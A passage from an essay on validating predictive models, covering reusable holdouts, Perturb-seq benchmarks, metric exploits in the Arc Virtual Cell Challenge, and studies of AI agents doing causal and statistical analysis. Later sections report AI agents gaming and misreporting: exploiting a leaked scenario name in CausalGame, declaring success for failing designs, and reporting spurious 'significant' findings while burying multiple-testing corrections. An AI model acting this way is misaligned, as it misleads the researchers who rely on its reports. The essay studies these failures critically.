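| A random part of the data | Chance findings | Anything the source itself produces, including confounding, selection bias and shortcuts |
| Another site or a later period | Shortcuts peculiar to the original source | Shortcuts and confounders that both sources share |
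| The results of some interventions | Associations that fail when someone sets a variable from outside | Leaks, because the results already exist |
| An experiment run after the prediction is fixed | The same associations, plus leaks and tuning to the test | Failures under conditions that nobody tried |

The invented hospital's drug-only model would pass a test on randomly held-out patients, and it would also pass at a second hospital with the same mix of patients and prescribing habits. But the error would be obvious if the second hospital assigned the drug by coin toss, because 17.5% of treated patients would die instead of the predicted 25%.

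An experiment run after a prediction is made tests it more strongly than one whose results already exist, because a developer can look at existing results and a language model may have read the published paper during training. The epidemiologists who used insurance records to imitate drug trials nearly always knew the trial's result beforehand. A test against existing results is almost as strong if they stay hidden until the prediction is made.

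Tests of the same kind can also differ a lot in difficulty. A held-out hospital may serve the same neighbourhood as the training hospital, and a held-out gene may have nearly the same function as one in the training set.

### How a test set wears out

Held-out data become less reliable as a test if developers keep consulting them. Suppose a contest has 1,000 test cases with yes-or-no answers and reports each entry's accuracy. A contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses, most of which score within two or three points of 50%. The contestant then reverses all the answers in any list that scored below 50%, so that every list is slightly better than chance on these cases, and submits the majority answer for each case. This entry will score about 60%, or about 79% if the contestant starts with 1,000 lists, but the same method would score only about 50% on new cases.

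In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and five co-authors published a partial remedy in *Science*, which they called the reusable holdout. The analyst can read the training data, but only a program can read the holdout. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a particular model.
2. The program calculates the figure on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with a little random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout.
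4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Someone who submitted random prediction rules to this program would mostly get back the rules' accuracy on the training data. They could not find out which rules happened to suit the holdout, so the majority vote would score no better there. The program is based on the theory of differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. It can answer an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose a gap between the two datasets. In a simulation with meaningless labels, a classifier appeared more than 60% accurate after repeated use of an ordinary holdout, while the reusable holdout correctly showed about 50%.

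The method protects only against chance, not against confounders. The added noise also makes small differences between models harder to detect, which is a drawback in contests where the top entries often have similar scores.

### Perturb-seq

A cell uses a gene by first copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene roughly indicates how active the gene is. In Perturb-seq, researchers use CRISPR, a tool for targeting chosen genes, to knock out a gene, repress it (CRISPRi) or activate it (CRISPRa), then count the RNA from thousands of genes in each individual cell. They usually do this in one large pool of cells, with a molecular label that shows which gene they altered in each cell. Cells receive these alterations largely at random, so the experiment resembles a randomised trial with hundreds of treatments.

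The measurements are noisy. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 90% of the values in such data are typically zero, because the method misses most of the RNA in a cell. Analysts therefore often average all the cells with the same alteration into a "pseudobulk profile".

Perturb-seq data come from interventions, so models trained on them mostly avoid the usual confounding between treatment and outcome. They can still rely on patterns that are not specific to the altered gene. Many genetic alterations stress the cell, and a stressed cell changes the activity of the same genes whatever caused the stress. A model can predict this shared response very well without capturing what any particular gene does.

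### Baselines that are hard to beat

In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well five foundation models for single-cell data and two other deep-learning models predict the effects of activating two genes at once. They compared the models with a simple baseline that added up the effects of activating each gene alone. If one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit and the other lowers it by 0.4, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.6 for the pair. It cannot predict interactions between the two genes because it assumes there are none.

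All seven models had larger errors than this additive baseline, as Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) also recounts. When the task was to find pairs of genes that interact, none of the models beat a baseline that predicts no change. Interactions are the main reason to want a complicated model here, since anyone with the single-gene results can add them up.

Mejia and colleagues replied that the usual measures of error favour such baselines. Most genes hardly respond to any one alteration, so an average over all genes mostly measures how little change a model predicts in the unaffected ones. Suppose 20 genes out of 1,000 change by 1 unit and the rest by 0. A baseline that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 0.020. A model that predicts all 20 exactly but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 has an error of 0.039, nearly twice as high, even though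 only the model has found the affected genes.

Correlation has a different weakness. Researchers often correlate predicted and measured differences from untreated control cells. These differences include a response common to all alterations and a response specific to each one. If the common response has four times as much variance across genes as the specific response, predicting only the common response gives a correlation of 0.89 for every alteration. In simulations and two real datasets, Mejia's team found that such a shift between control and altered cells could explain much of the success of the mean baseline, which predicts the same average profile for every alteration.

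They proposed measuring change from the average altered cell instead of from the controls, and giving more weight to genes that respond to the alteration. They also suggested estimating a ceiling on performance by splitting the cells with one alteration into two random halves and testing how well one half predicts the other, since no model should be expected to do much better than a repeat of the experiment. On these measures, the mean baseline scored no better than a null result, and an existing model improved when trained on the weighted error. Several of the same researchers later published a paper in *Nature Biotechnology* (2026) whose title states that deep-learning models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics.

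The criticism of the old measures is convincing, but the new weights come from the measured response, so genes that did not respond get almost no weight. A model that wrongly predicts large changes in hundreds of such genes would score only slightly worse. This matters a great deal for some uses, such as when a biologist will follow up every predicted change in the laboratory.

### Good averages, wrong genes

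*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, on data from seven studies. To make some tests harder, it held out cells or genes unlike those in the training data, while keeping the number of held-out cases the same as in a random selection.

One dataset covered 170 cancer cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can grow indefinitely. When the held-out lines were less like the training lines, the correlation between predicted and measured responses fell by 3%, but the overlap between the predicted and actual lists of the 50 most affected genes fell by 21%. When the held-out genes were unlike the training genes, the mean squared error improved by about 10%, while the overlap fell by 23%. Perhaps the unusual genes had weaker effects, which would make predictions of little change look accurate. Whatever the reason, a developer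 who measured only the error would have concluded that the unusual genes were easier to predict.

For pairs of genes, the models performed better when more of the pair had appeared in training. Among the genes with the largest responses, they got the direction wrong 36% of the time if neither member of the pair had appeared in training, 29% if one had and 23% if both had. Even when both had appeared, the overlap in the 50 most affected genes stayed below 20% for every model.

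The tests on unfamiliar drugs scored the predicted direction and size of gene responses separately, whereas a single score would combine them. Two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. A linear baseline got the overall size about right but predicted the direction correctly only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

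Adding more training data did not reliably improve predictions. Mao and colleagues added one dataset at a time to the training set for a target study that used the same cell line. One dataset from an earlier study improved all six measures on average, while another from the same earlier study made all six worse. Adjusting the datasets so that their control cells matched helped more reliably, raising accuracy on direction from 57% to between 61% and 63%.

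The choice of test cases can also make a model look better than it is. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested a majority vote, which predicts that each gene will do whatever it did most often in training. The vote was right 62% to 80% of the time on benchmarks that researchers had filtered, but its performance fell sharply on the full data. The filtering had selected cases that a rule with no knowledge of the alteration could get right.

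### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, set up an annual contest to test whether a model could replace a Perturb-seq experiment. For the first contest, in 2025, it repressed 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It used 150 of the genes for training, 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PRiMeFlow*). Contestants could also use any other data. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions and more than 300 made a final entry, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

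Arc scored the entries on three measures:

- Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and measured activity, over about 18,000 genes.
- The differential expression score is the share of the truly affected genes that the entry also identified as affected.
- The perturbation discrimination score checks whether the predicted effect of repressing a gene is closer to that gene's measured effect than to the measured effects of other genes. A perfect entry gets 1 and random guessing about 0.5.

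Arc rescaled each measure so that a perfect result scored 1 and a baseline, the average effect in the training data, scored 0. An entry that did worse than the baseline on a measure also scored 0 on it. The final score was the average of the three rescaled measures.

In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, contestant nathanlapierre731428 uses a single gene to explain what went wrong with the discrimination score. In the example, alteration P raises the gene's activity by 1 unit and alteration Q raises it by 0.1. The table shows three possible predictions for P.

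| Prediction for P | Distance from P's true effect | Distance from Q's true effect | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exactly right) | 0 | 0.9 | P |
| 0.5 (too small) | 0.5 | 0.4 | Q |
| 10 (ten times too large) | 9 | 9.9 | P |

The wildly exaggerated prediction scores as well as the perfect one, and better than the one that was only half a unit off. When a prediction is larger than every real effect, its distance from each effect is the prediction's size minus the effect's size, or plus it if the two go in opposite directions. The prediction's size is the same in every comparison, so it cancels out and only the directions matter. Exaggerating the prediction for Q would lower its score in this example, because the prediction would then be closer to P. But two alterations rarely shift every one of thousands of genes in the same direction as each other, and inflating the predictions usually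 raised the score.

The error measure should have prevented this, but the floor at zero removed the penalty. Compare two invented entries, with all scores on Arc's scale:

| Entry | Affected genes | Discrimination | Error | Average with the floor | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sizes | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exaggerated, with 37 times the baseline's error | 0.15 | 0.60 | −36 | 0.25 | −11.75 |

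According to nathanlapierre731428's analysis, the winning entry's error was over 37 times the baseline's, and that was still the lowest error among the top ten. Without the floor, all of the top 50 would have had negative scores. This was reward hacking because the entries scored high on the proxy while predicting gene activity far less accurately than a crude average.

### Tricks with the data

*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes teams that multiplied their scores without improving their models. They increased the variance of their predictions or applied the log1p transformation, which replaces each count x with log(1 + x). In some cases, random data treated this way scored higher than the best models.

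The differential expression score shows why this could work. Contestants submitted their own control cells as well as the altered ones, and some transformed the altered cells but left the controls as plain counts. A gene with a count of 100 then appeared to drop to 4.6, a 22-fold fall, and a gene with a count of 1 appeared to drop to 0.7. Every gene looked affected. When an entry named too many affected genes, the scoring program kept only those with the largest changes, which here were the most active genes. Very active genes also pass the statistical test for a real change most often, so the list was a fairly good guess for any alteration.

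Arc updated its program to reject entries that mixed the two formats, but a student team found a way around the new check. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, claudiachu99 explains that the team set its control cells to nearly zero and submitted the average control cell as the prediction for every gene. On the training data, this gave a differential expression score of 0.32 without any attempt to predict what any gene does. The team thought of it too late to try it on the leaderboard.

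A score of about 0.4 was close to the maximum, because nathanlapierre731428 got 0.39 when scoring one half of the real cells against the other. Many "affected" genes had almost no activity in either group, and one or two stray molecules were enough for them to pass the statistical test. For alterations with weak effects, nearly all the genes counted as right answers were noise.

Arc also leaked information about the answers by telling contestants how many cells it had measured for each test gene and how much RNA it had typically found in them. Repressing an important gene can kill cells or slow their growth, so contestants could use these figures to tell roughly how large the effect was. The student team matched each test gene to the training gene with the most similar figures and copied its cells, which earned 5.8 points out of 100 under the corrected scoring. In an earlier attempt they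 had matched genes by the spelling of their names, which worked slightly better than matching them by known function. They caution that this comparison was uneven, because about half the genes had no similar name and the team predicted no effect for them.

### Arc's account and the Generalist Prize

Arc acknowledged that almost all entries had done worse than the baseline on error, so top teams had concentrated on the other two measures. It did not quite regard the discrimination score's sensitivity to the size of predictions as a fault, and argued that teams still had to capture real biology to do well at finding affected genes. This is partly right, because multiplying a prediction by 20 adds no information, so an inflated entry with a high discrimination score must have had many of the directions right. But the student team's score of 0.32 suggests that finding affected genes did not require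 much biology.

The winning teams openly described their methods. The first-place team, from the company BioMap Research, reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines, so it gave its network two simple statistics as inputs: how often each gene had been affected in training, and the gene's average activity. The second-place team designed its entry around the scoring formula, which gave discrimination about twice the weight of differential expression. The third-place team multiplied its predictions by a factor chosen to maximise the discrimination score.

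Old methods also did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a regression method from 1970 came 15th. A similar entry by nathanlapierre731428 came 38th and had the highest correlation of any entry. He assumed that if repressing two genes has similar effects in other cells, it will have similar effects in these cells. He suspects, but can't prove, that many deep-learning models end up using the same idea with far more computation.

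Arc did not want to change the rules mid-contest, so it added a $100,000 Generalist Prize. It ranked the 50 highest-scoring final entries on seven measures, the original three plus four others, such as the correlation between predicted and measured changes. Altos Labs won with the best average rank. Seven measures are harder to inflate at once, and teams had less time to try. But the entries had already qualified on the flawed score, and an average rank compares entries only with each other, so an entry could win without beating the baseline on any measure.

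### The 2026 challenge

For the second contest, Arc ran Perturb-seq on six cell lines and released no training set. Contestants received only untreated cells from each line and a list of genes, and had to predict what repressing each gene would do (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Arc used three lines for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. The final ranking combined six measures, because Arc had concluded that a narrow score encourages teams to work on the score instead of the biology.

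Illumina (2026), a maker of gene-sequencing machines, announced in November that its laboratory had won Arc's virtual cell competition. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina scored 0.4399 and the next six teams scored between 0.315 and 0.335. Illumina had its own Perturb-seq data from more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up, two independent researchers, had no such data of their own, but they cleaned and combined 222 public datasets. A team from the drug company Xaira came third with a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells.

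The leading teams looked up what repressing the same gene had done in other cell lines and adjusted the result to fit the new one, rather than predicting it from the untreated cells alone. Xaira also used existing experiments, combining them with its foundation model's output. The teams could do this because public data from one common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes, and data from two other lines covered 298. Almost none of the genes were new, so the test measured how well known effects transfer to an unfamiliar cell line.

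Arc's analysis suggests that the models transferred too much between cell lines, capturing the shared response to a repressed gene but missing much of how the responses differ. Among the ten best models on the leaderboard, the predicted responses to the same repressed gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. The true gap is probably smaller, because noise makes even identical responses look different when measured. Staying near the shared response is also reasonable for a model that cannot predict the differences. Still, David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award ceremony that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

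The models also predicted too many effects. On the leaderboard data, repressing a gene typically affected between 22 and 44 other genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 and Xaira's between 122 and 136. A team could evidently do very well on the new measures despite many false positives. In the final test, all the models did noticeably worse on a brain-tumour cell line, in which repressing a gene typically affected 102 others, than on the other two lines, in which it affected 25 and 32.

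Across 638 teams, scores on the separate final test correlated strongly with leaderboard scores, so most teams had not merely adapted to the leaderboard. The order was much less stable among the top 20. The runners-up rose from fifth on the leaderboard to second, and Xaira's team fell from second. Arc found that changing only how an entry turned its average predictions into individual cells could shift its score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

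### Proteins tested in the laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose language models had designed new proteins to bind to five chosen targets. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five. According to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*, about 11% of the designs bound.

This is the strongest of the four kinds of hold-out, because nobody could have measured a protein that did not yet exist. The result is also much harder to inflate. A contestant could gain points by multiplying a predicted gene response by 20, but exaggerating a protein's predicted binding strength does not change how strongly it binds.

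An 11% success rate can be good for design, even though it would be very poor for forecasting. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, and the failures cost only the money spent testing them. But a biologist who wanted to use a model instead of running a Perturb-seq experiment would need most of its predictions to be right, and would have no easy way to tell which ones were wrong.

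Judging how much the language models contributed still requires a baseline, such as the share of designs that bind when specialised protein models produce them, or when someone makes small random changes to proteins already known to bind. Specialised models also helped with OpenAI's designs by supplying sequences and choosing candidates, so the 11% reflects the whole system.

### What a successful experiment leaves open

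Experiments cover only a tiny part of what a model might have to predict. The 300 genes in each Virtual Cell Challenge are about 1.5% of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. Those 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and the effect of intervening on a pair can depend on the cell type, the dose and the time since the intervention. If a model predicts 300 held-out effects well, that is some reason to trust its predictions for similar genes in similar cells. Performance can drop quickly outside that range, as the brain-tumour line shows.

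The measurement is usually a proxy as well. Perturb-seq counts RNA, but a cell's behaviour also depends on its proteins, shape and surroundings. In *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, Plesa (2026) points out that the standard method kills the cell and so records only a single moment, and complains that researchers now treat the genes active at that moment as the cell's whole state. A drug could bring RNA levels back to normal without curing anything, just as other drugs suppressed extra heartbeats without saving patients. Similarly, a protein that binds to its target in a dish may do nothing useful in a patient, and only a clinical trial can show whether it does.

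A correct prediction does not show that the model has learned the mechanism, as the transformer that fitted ellipses to planetary orbits illustrates. A model can predict the effect of repressing a gene by copying the result from another cell line, and a protein designer can succeed by imitating shapes that have bound to similar targets before. These shortcuts are good enough for many purposes, but they fail when the new case differs from the old ones in a way that affects the outcome.

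Researchers can test for this by choosing interventions for which copying gives the wrong answer. In the 2025 contest, nathanlapierre731428 found that the genes that were easy to predict were mostly those whose effects resembled other genes' effects in the same way as in earlier datasets. The hard ones behaved differently in the contest's stem cells, and it was unclear whether any method could predict them. A contest scored only on such genes would have lower scores, but it would show whether a model can predict more than it could copy from its training experiments.

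## Tests of AI agents that analyse data and run experiments

The models in the Virtual Cell Challenges had to make predictions from experiments that other people had chosen. An AI agent (here, a language model that can run code and use other tools over many steps) can choose its own experiments, so in principle it is not limited to the data it is given. Researchers have used simulated worlds to test whether agents make use of this ability. They have also given agents finished datasets and counted how often the agents report effects that do not exist.

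### The drone game

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to design a drone that survives missions in a hostile canyon. The agent decides how much armour to put on each of seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. It usually starts with records of past flights, but only of drones that came back. It can then send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches and see how many survive. Finally, it submits one design and a short report explaining the choice. The game flies 1,000 drones of that design, and the agent wins if at least a set share of them survive, usually 75%.

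A hidden structural causal model determines what happens to each drone. In the "antenna trap", storms can destroy the antenna. A fully working antenna emits signals that add 75 percentage points to the drone's chance of being detected, while losing the antenna cuts the base chance by 70%. Drones with broken antennas therefore survive more often and are common in the records. An agent that sees this damage may decide to strengthen the antenna, which lowers survival. The best design gives the antenna no armour, and about 82% of such drones survive. This is selection bias, because the records leave out the lost drones, many of which had working antennas.

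The "deployment-zone trap" has a hidden confounder and is modelled on a mistake by William Farr, a Victorian statistician who thought that living at a higher altitude protected people from cholera, when the cause was contaminated water in low-lying areas. In the game, the mission zone determines both the drone's altitude, which the agent can see, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which it can't. Low zones have more interference, and interference makes missions fail. Drones that fly higher therefore succeed more often in the records, which can lead an agent to buy a better engine to fly higher, even though this doesn't reduce the interference. The solution is a shield plus a signal filter, one of five optional modules. At the recommended settings, these remove 92.5% of the interference, and about 80% of the drones survive.

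A simple experiment should be enough to solve the antenna trap. An agent could send out 100 drones with no antenna armour and 100 with the usual amount. If 82% of the first group and about half of the second survive, the difference is about five times its standard error. The deployment-zone trap takes more searching because the agent also has to find the right module.

### How the agents did

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios, with three attempts at each. The models date from 2025 and 2026, and all are older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 generations. When the models worked as agents over many turns, their average survival rates ranged from 49.5% to 68.0%, and all but two were above 57%. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave a survival rate of 49.0%, and submitting a random design gave 52.0%. The table groups the scenarios and shows the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5,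 separately.

| Scenarios | Average of 30 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna trap (6 versions) | 72.0% | 79.0% | 75% |
| Deployment-zone trap (6 versions) | 63.2% | 69.9% | 75% |
| Deployment-zone trap, conditions change | 32.7% | 31.2% | 75% |
| Noisy weather data, conditions change | 25.3% | 27.3% | 55% |

The overall averages understate how well the best agents handled the antenna trap. In the last two scenarios, conditions changed between the agent's experiments and the final test. Without those scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 would have averaged 74.4%. In the weather scenario, for example, storms fell from 70% of missions to 30%, which reversed the best antenna setting. An agent could understand the old conditions perfectly and still fail. Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents, by contrast, assumes that the agent knows what has changed.

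The published figure for the best possible survival rate is also doubtful in one case. Chen and colleagues put it at 78% to 85%, depending on the type of scenario, but several models averaged more than 85% on one version of the antenna trap, and one reached 92.6%.

The clearest evidence that biased records misled the agents is that average survival in the two main traps rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the agents received a balanced sample of flights instead of survivors only. Agents also did about four points better in each trap when they received no records, although models working in a single turn showed no such consistent gain. An agent with 200 drones to experiment on should not need good records, so the agents probably gave too much weight to the records and too little to their own experiments.

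More computation did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary setting, 67.8% with more reasoning and 65.4% with the most. Better software for running the agents raised survival by an average of 6.9 points across five models, but they stayed well below 75%.

### Good designs without good explanations

Three language models graded the agents' reports. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, and a high survival rate did not guarantee it. In the deployment-zone trap, only two sessions reached the top band for survival, and neither earned that credit.

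Agents were better at searching for a good design than at explaining one. In one version of the antenna trap, the starting design was better than any similar design but not the best overall. Many agents moved away from it, and average survival was 77.5%, the highest for any scenario. But the graders found neither a meaningful experiment nor a causal mechanism in 68% of the agentic sessions.

An agent might understand more than it writes in a short report, so the researchers also looked at the designs it tried and submitted. In 9.7% of antenna-trap sessions, the agent tried a nearly unarmoured antenna and then submitted a well-armoured one. The researchers also counted it as a failure when an agent tried no more than two values for at least one part, which happened in 74% of sessions. This second measure is less convincing, because a careful experimenter holds most parts fixed to isolate the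 effect of one.

Small batches make it easy to choose a design by luck. If an agent tested ten designs on 20 drones each, and every design had a true survival rate of 70%, the best batch would typically show about 85%. Among sessions with survival of 75% to 85% during exploration, those with sound causal reasoning did 3.0 points better in the final test and the others did 4.5 points worse. This suggests that understanding the causes protects against being misled by lucky results, though few sessions showed it.

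Some agents bypassed the experiments. An early version of the game's interface accidentally revealed each scenario's internal name, such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift". Thirteen models repeated the name in their reports, each in 20% to 62% of its trials, and survival in those trials was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers fixed the leak. This reward hacking exploited a flaw in the environment and involved no misleading dataset. The main results come from the corrected version. In another 39 sessions, agents declared success for designs that fell clearly short of the threshold.

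### Misleading names and misleading memories

The drone game combines statistical reasoning with planning and search. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests statistical reasoning more directly. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions about simulated datasets, five on each of 15 problems such as selection bias and working out which of two variables is the cause. The five questions give progressively less help. The easiest might name the confounder and include an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest gives no hints.

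Ten models answered the problems in two ways, by reading the raw data and by writing code to analyse it. Writing code improved scores in all six categories of problem. Without code, the models had the most trouble with indirect effects and with judging whether a result would hold in another population.

Background knowledge can mislead a model when it analyses data. In one example, the researchers simulated data on a drink that was either good or bad for health, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four combinations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. All three were therefore right in two cases out of four, the result expected from random guessing. These models are now two or more generations out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

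Agents can also learn spurious correlations from the notes that many of them store on earlier tasks and retrieve when they seem relevant. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to heat food. Because of the type of task, the robot retrieves notes that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is the right action for the same reason. The robot may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a note mentions one. Each time it does so, it stores another example, which strengthens the pattern.

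The study tested four memory systems with three language models on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. With Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks, memory raised accuracy from 52% to between 64% and 86%. But on questions designed to make the agent rely on a correlation produced by an unrecorded common cause, the share of spurious reasoning rose from 7% to between 62% and 77%. Part of this increase comes from the comparison itself, because an agent without a memory has no stored pattern to follow. The result still shows that retrieving more relevant memories is not enough to prevent spurious reasoning, because a misleading memory can look as relevant as a useful one.

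### Reporting the significant result

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who cannot find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. An agent that runs many correct analyses and reports only the most striking one has the second problem. This is the multiple-testing problem, but an agent can run hundreds of tests in minutes.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants each, in which the programme had no effect on anything. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. A single test chosen in advance would give p ≤ 0.05 about 5% of the time. The agents reported such a result far more often:

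| Agent (November 2026) | Datasets with a "significant" finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. An analyst who tested all 18 and reported the best result would find something "significant" about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. The higher rates suggest that some agents also searched through subgroups or sets of control variables.

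The analyses were mostly sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. The problem was that the agent had used the same data to choose the analysis and to test for an effect. This happened with real data as well as simulated data. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets that combined records from three published experiments with a randomly shuffled or invented treatment.

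Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their work, typically counting more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding. Depending on the agent, between 31% and 85% of the reports on significant findings opened without giving any concrete reason to doubt the result.

### Correcting the p-value by rerunning the agent

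Nobody can rerun a human researcher with the memory of the data erased, but an agent can start afresh as often as needed. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, p.
2. A program draws smaller random samples from the dataset and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. It separates the samples where the p-value is p or lower from the rest.
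3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, analyse samples from both groups. They choose the original analysis in a share a of the favourable samples and a share b of the others.

The corrected p-value is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays the same. In one test, GPT-6-Luna was asked for a compelling finding on immigration from survey data covering 46 countries. It tried six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest result: people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to think the government should be responsible for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). Fresh copies of the model chose this analysis in 15.8% of favourable samples and 6.4% of the others, so the corrected p-value is about 0.03.

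With enough reruns, the method reduced false findings in the simulated trials from 98% to 5%. It also missed more real effects. The corrected test detected one effect 49% of the time, while a test chosen in advance would detect it 79% of the time. The method corrects only for the search. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, so the association could still come from a confounder.

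### What instructions change

Telling an agent what to believe can affect its results, but this seems to depend on the model. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 either pro- or anti-immigration views and told them all to analyse similar survey data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The agents then tended to report results that suited their views. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Reviewers would have had trouble noticing, since an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses on this and three other questions.

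When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test, they got similar results with Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But GPT-6-Luna had not become resistant to every kind of pressure, since it found "significant" effects in 98% of the trials with no effect.

Explicitly asking an agent for supporting evidence can change its conclusion more than it changes its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a test in which two agents were told to choose the defensible analysis that came closest to a hypothesis. For one agent, the share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%, but its overall verdict flipped. For the other agent, the share barely changed.

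Agents sometimes refuse to search for statistical significance. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose by p-value, and its choice of analysis did not measurably depend on the result. Disguising the data made little difference, so recognising the study does not fully explain this behaviour. But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

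Fixing the analysis before the agent sees the data would prevent this kind of selection if the agent followed the plan. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately left the original studies' preregistered plans out of the agents' instructions, so their results do not show how well agents follow one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration cannot protect studies in which a language model produces or labels the data. A researcher could try many prompts on an existing model before registering the one that gives the desired result. Registering the study for a model that does not exist yet, as the title proposes, would prevent this.

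### Games and real laboratories

These tests may underrate agents. An agent can make little use of what it knows about biology or economics in a scenario about a drone in an invented canyon, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are much simpler than real research. A scientist who knows how radar works might suspect the antenna at once. Agents in real laboratories can also succeed without a correct explanation, for example by testing many protein designs and keeping those that bind.

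The objection is fair for the drone game, where a limit of ten batches leaves little room for error. It is weaker for data analysis, because GPT-6-Luna did almost as badly with real study data as with simulated data. Domain knowledge can also mislead, as it did with the drink UltraSugar. Real research has more variables and more possible explanations than the game, so the game may be too easy in that respect.

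New data is probably the most useful thing a laboratory offers an agent. A second, randomised experiment with the analysis fixed in advance would expose most of the false findings in the employment trials, since the same programs rarely produced findings on fresh datasets. But an agent has to use part of its budget on that experiment, and in the drone game many agents did not use their available experiments to check the pattern in the records.

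## Head-to-head tests of methods for removing spurious correlations

Hospitals and developers often have only the data they have already collected, whereas the agents in the drone game could send out more drones to check a suspicious pattern. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for separating stable patterns from spurious ones in existing data. The papers that introduce these methods usually report success, but comparisons under equal conditions have given more mixed results.

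### Patterns that hold in every environment

Suppose two hospitals want to predict the lung damage on a patient's scan from two entries in the records: past exposure to dust, and the dose of a drug that doctors chose after seeing the scan. Exposure causes damage, and damage affects the dose. At hospital A, doctors give sicker patients more of the drug. At hospital B, they worry about side effects and give sicker patients less. With everything measured from its average, in suitable units:

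- damage = exposure + noise
- dose at A = damage + noise
- dose at B = −damage + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. Exposure has variance 1 at A and 4 at B, where many patients are miners. The table shows the best linear predictor of damage using each set of features.

| Features used | Coefficients at A | Coefficients at B | Error variance at A and B | Same at both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | No |
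| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Dose | 0.67 | −0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| Exposure, dose | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | No |

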